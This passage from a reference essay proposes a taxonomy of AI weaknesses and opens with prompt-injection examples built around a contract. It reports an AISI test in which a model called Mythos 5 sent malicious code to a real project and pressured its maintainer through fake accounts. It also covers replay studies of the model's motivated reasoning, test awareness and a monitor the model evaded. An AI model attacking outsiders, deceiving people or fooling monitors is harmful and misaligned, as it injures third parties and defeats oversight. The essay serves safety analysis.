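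Now suppose there is no attacker. The contract contains an ordinary request for its human reader to send the other party copies of all the annexes, and the agent takes this as an instruction and sends them. NIST's scheme has no place for this failure because there was no attack. Microsoft would probably move it from prompt injection to "misinterpretation of instructions", a safety failure rather than a security one. In MAST the label would stay the same. The developer's mistake is also the same, since the product again let a document's text act as a command. Similarly, the apostrophe in the name "O'Neill" can break a badly built query even when nobody intends harm.

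## What an AI weakness taxonomy would need

A taxonomy of AI weaknesses would need a single list that covers both faults in the software around a model and learned dispositions, which are tendencies the model acquires in training. CWE already describes the software faults fairly well but has very little on learned dispositions. The design below is this reference's own proposal, based on what has worked and failed in CWE.

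### The design

Each entry would describe a failure on four axes, with only one kind of thing on each:

- Condition: the circumstances in which the failure occurs, such as the task, the inputs and the access the system has.
- Behaviour: what the system does, in terms that somebody reading its logs could check.
- Cause: what a developer would have to change to stop the behaviour.
- Consequence: the harm that can follow.

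The condition and the behaviour define the entry. The cause may stay blank until it is known, and the consequence is not used to classify the failure. In the supplier's contract example, the leak triggered by an attacker's hidden instruction and the one triggered by an ordinary request would have separate entries because the conditions differ, but an analyst could still count them together by behaviour.

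Every entry needs a permanent number that carries no meaning, as in CWE. The old records under "Insecure Temporary File" show that the number alone isn't enough, so an incident record should also hold the values on the four axes. If editors later split an entry by condition, a script could reassign the old records using those values.

CWE relies on its editors to notice causal links. In an AI weakness taxonomy, whoever files an incident would list the entries involved in order, and a program would count how often each sequence occurs. The taxonomy needs a "leads to" link between causes and results, and an "amplifies" link for a flaw that makes a behaviour more harmful without causing it.

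Some incidents will fit no entry, and analysts need separate labels for "no entry fits" and "not enough evidence". Suppose they file 400 incidents, of which 100 lack evidence and 60 fit no entry. Then 25 percent of all incidents lack evidence, and 20 percent of the remaining 300 fit no entry. The editors should publish both rates with each release but should not set a target for either, because the easiest way to meet one is to force incidents into entries that don't fit.

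Finally, the editors should test agreement before a release, using people who did not help write the definitions. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement in the earlier labelling studies, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 200 incidents into system flaws and learned dispositions, and agree on 170, or 85 percent. If each calls 30 percent of the incidents "learned", they would agree by chance on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64, well below the raw agreement of 0.85. Each axis needs its own test, since people may agree on what a system did but disagree on why. Any pass mark would be a matter of judgement, but the release should not include an axis on which independent readers agree little more than chance would predict.

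### A flaw in the surrounding system

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

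AISI's own set-up contributed. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models were not told to avoid the internet. Cyber Daily adds that AISI had misconfigured the tasks, so they had no apparent solution, and had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly to avoid social engineering.

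CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, covers only the model's access. The protected data was inside a simulated network, so the model did not need the ability to change public websites. MITRE's alternate term for the entry, "Excessive Agency", describes this well. The disabled filters are a missing protection rather than an excess of privilege, and the unsolvable task is hard to place anywhere in CWE.

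An entry for the access could be a narrower form of CWE-250. Its number, like the other "AIW" number below, is invented.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number | AIW-0001 |
| Name | Agent Able to Act on Outside Parties Without Need |
| Condition | An agent's task concerns a defined system, but the agent can also reach parties outside it |
| Behaviour | The surrounding software carries out the agent's actions on those parties without checking them against the limits of the task |
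| Cause | Network or account settings that allow more than the task requires, by choice or by mistake |
| Possible consequences | Damage to outside systems, leaked data, deception of outsiders |
| Links | Narrower form of CWE-250; amplifies AIW-0002 |
| Evidence that would confirm it | A fixed script, with no model involved, can perform the same action through the same settings. Removing the access blocks the action every time and leaves the task possible |
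| Evidence against it | Nobody could complete the task without the access |
| Remedy | Block every outside connection that is not on a list of permitted ones |
| Do not use for | The model's choice to use the access |

If a short script can do the same thing, the flaw doesn't depend on the model, and one successful trial confirms it.

The "amplifies" link follows MITRE's description of CWE-250, in which unnecessary privileges can amplify the consequences of other weaknesses. Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer without internet access, although that access did not make it attack anyone.

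Separating the access from the conduct also makes incidents easier to compare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Those models also ran without cyber safeguards, but they had internet access by accident and had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without it. The AISI and Anthropic incidents could all share AIW-0001, with the cause recorded as "by choice" for AISI and "by mistake" for Anthropic. The false instruction would need its own entry because it gave the models a reason to think their targets were simulated.

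### Testing rival causes of the conduct

The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. If the set-up fully explains the attacks, they don't need their own entry in the taxonomy. The attacks might also have been an honest mistake. At the time of its first disclosure, AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

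In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by replaying the incident. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's full working log with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the task from there in a simulator without internet access. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

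The clarifications had no effect on how often Mythos 5 attacked, and it continued in every trial even with all 16. They should have made attacks rarer if the model had attacked because it lacked this information. When asked separately, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, even with only about four clarifications. An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation for these trials.

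The lack of a prohibition explains more. When the team also added a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued the attack in only three of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find the three cases concerning, but the large drop suggests that AISI's failure to give such an instruction contributed to the incident. How much it contributed is uncertain, because the team added the prohibition to the 16 clarifications and did so when the attack was already under way.

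To test whether the set-up was the explanation, the researchers ran eight models without cyber filters on 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not attacking |
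|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
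| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

A permissive set-up can't by itself account for a range from 0 to 60 percent, so Willison's explanation is incomplete, and something about the models also matters.

The low figures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attempt one where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 usually ran out of room for its long reasoning before the run ended. The later Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, a question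 the table alone can't settle.

The unsolvable task also remains a possible cause. The clarifications were about the maintainer and the internet, not about whether the challenge had a solution, and the simulated challenges all began with a record of failed attempts. Running the same challenges in solvable and unsolvable versions would test whether unsolvability is a cause.

### An entry for the conduct

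The replays give enough evidence for a provisional entry.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Number | AIW-0002 |
| Name | Harmful Action Against Outside Parties in Pursuit of a Task |
| Condition | An agent is working on a long task, earlier attempts have failed, and it has information showing that an outside party is real |
| Behaviour | The agent prepares or attempts a harmful action against that party without authorisation |
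| Cause | Learned in training; the part of training responsible is not established |
| Possible consequences | Damage to outside systems, leaked data, deception of outsiders |
| Links | AIW-0001 amplifies it |
| Evidence that would confirm it | In repeated simulated trials, the behaviour continues after the agent receives accurate information about the party. With the same surrounding software, the rate differs between models |
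| Evidence against it | The behaviour stops once the information is accurate, or the instructions permitted the action |
| Report with every rate | Model version, number of trials, conditions, and the share of trials in which the model suspected a test |
| Remedy | Further training, with new trials for each version. Until these succeed, apply the remedy for AIW-0001 |
| Do not use for | Actions that follow an attacker's hidden instructions (see CWE-1427) |

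Unlike the entry for access, this one needs many trials, because the same model in the same situation attacks in some runs but not others. The condition "earlier attempts have failed" should be removed if models behave the same way without it.

The name leaves out the researchers' main hypothesis, "motivated reasoning". Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human developers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to go ahead. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

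The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. If the weakness's name included "motivated reasoning", analysts would have to accept this explanation before they could record the behaviour. If the explanation later proved wrong, the name would mislead people, though the behaviour and the trials would still be worth recording.

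### When nobody can find the cause

CWE is useful largely because a weakness, such as a badly built SQL query, can be repaired at a specific place in the code. A failure that a model has learned may have no such place. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer and colleagues) lists polluted training data, reused model weights and faulty code as possible sources of a vulnerability in an AI system, and warns that it may be impossible to prove which one was responsible. A list of learned failures might then classify them only by symptom, as the old CVE heading "denial of service" did.

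A complete explanation of a model's inner workings might reveal such causes, but research teams at two companies have made that goal less of a priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to research it expects to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift to the needs of current safety work, including the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models become more capable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

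But researchers can find the cause of one behaviour without completely explaining the network. Lindsey's team now investigates the causes of particular incidents, and Google DeepMind argues that its researchers can make a significant difference without near-complete understanding.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small experiment that traced a weakness in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to a single "refusal" feature, a pattern of activity inside the network. The model correctly answered all 129 questions with two possible answers each, but when the questions came with a statement that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Suppressing the feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

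For someone trying to repair the model, this counts as a cause because changing it changed the behaviour. However, choosing between two answers is far simpler than a long hacking task, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. The feature also explains only how the model produced wrong answers, not which part of its training led it to do so.

For most learned failures, then, the taxonomy has to work without a known cause, which it can do because a condition and a behaviour define each entry. MITRE already accepts that an insecure behaviour can count as a weakness whether it comes from code or from data. AISI also learned a good deal about Mythos 5 without looking inside it, by changing one condition at a time. Developers can act on the results, for example by removing unneeded access and stating the limits of the task.

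Defining entries this way has drawbacks. Two unrelated causes can produce the same behaviour, and a remedy for one may not affect the other. If researchers later identify both causes, the editors would have to split the entry. A single cause can also produce several behaviours. If rewards for finishing tasks lead a model both to attack outsiders and to cheat in tests, the taxonomy would list two failures even though a developer has one thing to fix. Once somebody had demonstrated the shared cause, the editors could connect it to both entries with "leads to" links.

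The cause field should therefore include the strength of the evidence. "Demonstrated" would mean that changing the cause changed the behaviour, as with the refusal feature. "Suspected" would cover the proposed effect of training on Mythos 5. "Not established" would be an acceptable permanent answer.

### Why a ranking would be premature

The data needed to rank a Top 25 of AI failures doesn't exist. MITRE's ranking of software weaknesses depends on CVE, a single list with common rules for what counts as a vulnerability. In June 2025, Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents, which ranged from 31 entries to more than 4,500. Some included ethical failures or criminal use of AI, and five relied on public material such as press reports and research papers. Merging the collections would count some incidents several times and group together incidents that have little in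 common.

Developers also keep their own records. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced on its *Alignment* page a report on unintended actions by its models in tests and internal use. Such reports are valuable, but a developer that searches harder for failures will report more of them, and a ranking might make it appear less safe than a developer that doesn't search.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often each failure occurs, because that also depends on how many opportunities there were for it to occur. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed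 some, and found the same four incidents.

| What the incidents are compared with | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts in the first search | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rates differ by a factor of about 50, although they describe the same four incidents. Both are correct, but the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of the 481 million transcripts. In AISI's test, by contrast, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. Outsiders can't choose the right comparison because only the developer has the transcripts.

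Failures also change with each model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by October AISI had tested its successor, Mythos 5.1, whose rate of attempted attacks was 0.3 percent, down from 60 percent for Mythos 5. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The records behind the 2025 Top 25 cover a full year, which is reasonable for buffer overflows because old code stays in use and programmers keep making the same mistake. A year of AI incidents would mix models that behave very differently, some of them already replaced.

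Until there is a common record, it would be better to publish a rate for each entry and model version under stated conditions, as AISI has done for these eight models. Readers could then compare models on one failure without relying on a single score that combines failures measured in different ways.

### Use in a risk assessment

A developer or regulator assessing a model's risks could use the taxonomy to check coverage. For each entry, the assessor would record a test result, a reason the entry doesn't apply, or a note that nobody tested it. If the assessor tests 28 of 40 entries and explains why 7 don't apply, a reader can see which five are untested and ask about them. Without a shared list, readers would have to notice on their own that a risk had been left out.

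The four axes make the check more precise. An assessor may have tested for AIW-0002 only in short tasks, or only with an explicit prohibition in place. AISI's replays show that such a prohibition can greatly reduce the rate, so a good result under that condition is weak evidence of how the system will behave for a customer who forgets to include one.

Shared entry numbers would also let assessors combine evidence from different organisations. Järviniemi and colleagues point to incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google went after real targets. If each company filed its cases under the same entries, an assessor could see which conditions recur and test a new model under them. To add up the cases, assessors would still need a common rule for what counts as one incident.

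Some failures would still be undercounted because monitors miss them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A low count from such monitors could mean that a failure is rare or that the monitors are easily misled.

Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, but its true rate could still be above zero. By a common rule of thumb, no events in n independent trials means the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 1 percent. The 300 runs were three runs of each of 100 scenarios, so they were not fully independent, and the model may have recognised the test. Even a true rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 attempted attacks in a million similar tasks.

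An assessment based on a taxonomy cannot prove that the taxonomy is complete. Neither can an estimate of unseen kinds, such as Good and Turing's, because it assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. Before July 2026, an assessor could have worked through a careful list of AI failures that had no entry like AIW-0002. AISI, whose job is to look for such dangers, did not anticipate how far the agents would go. It now stresses that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Such protection can also work against unlisted failures.
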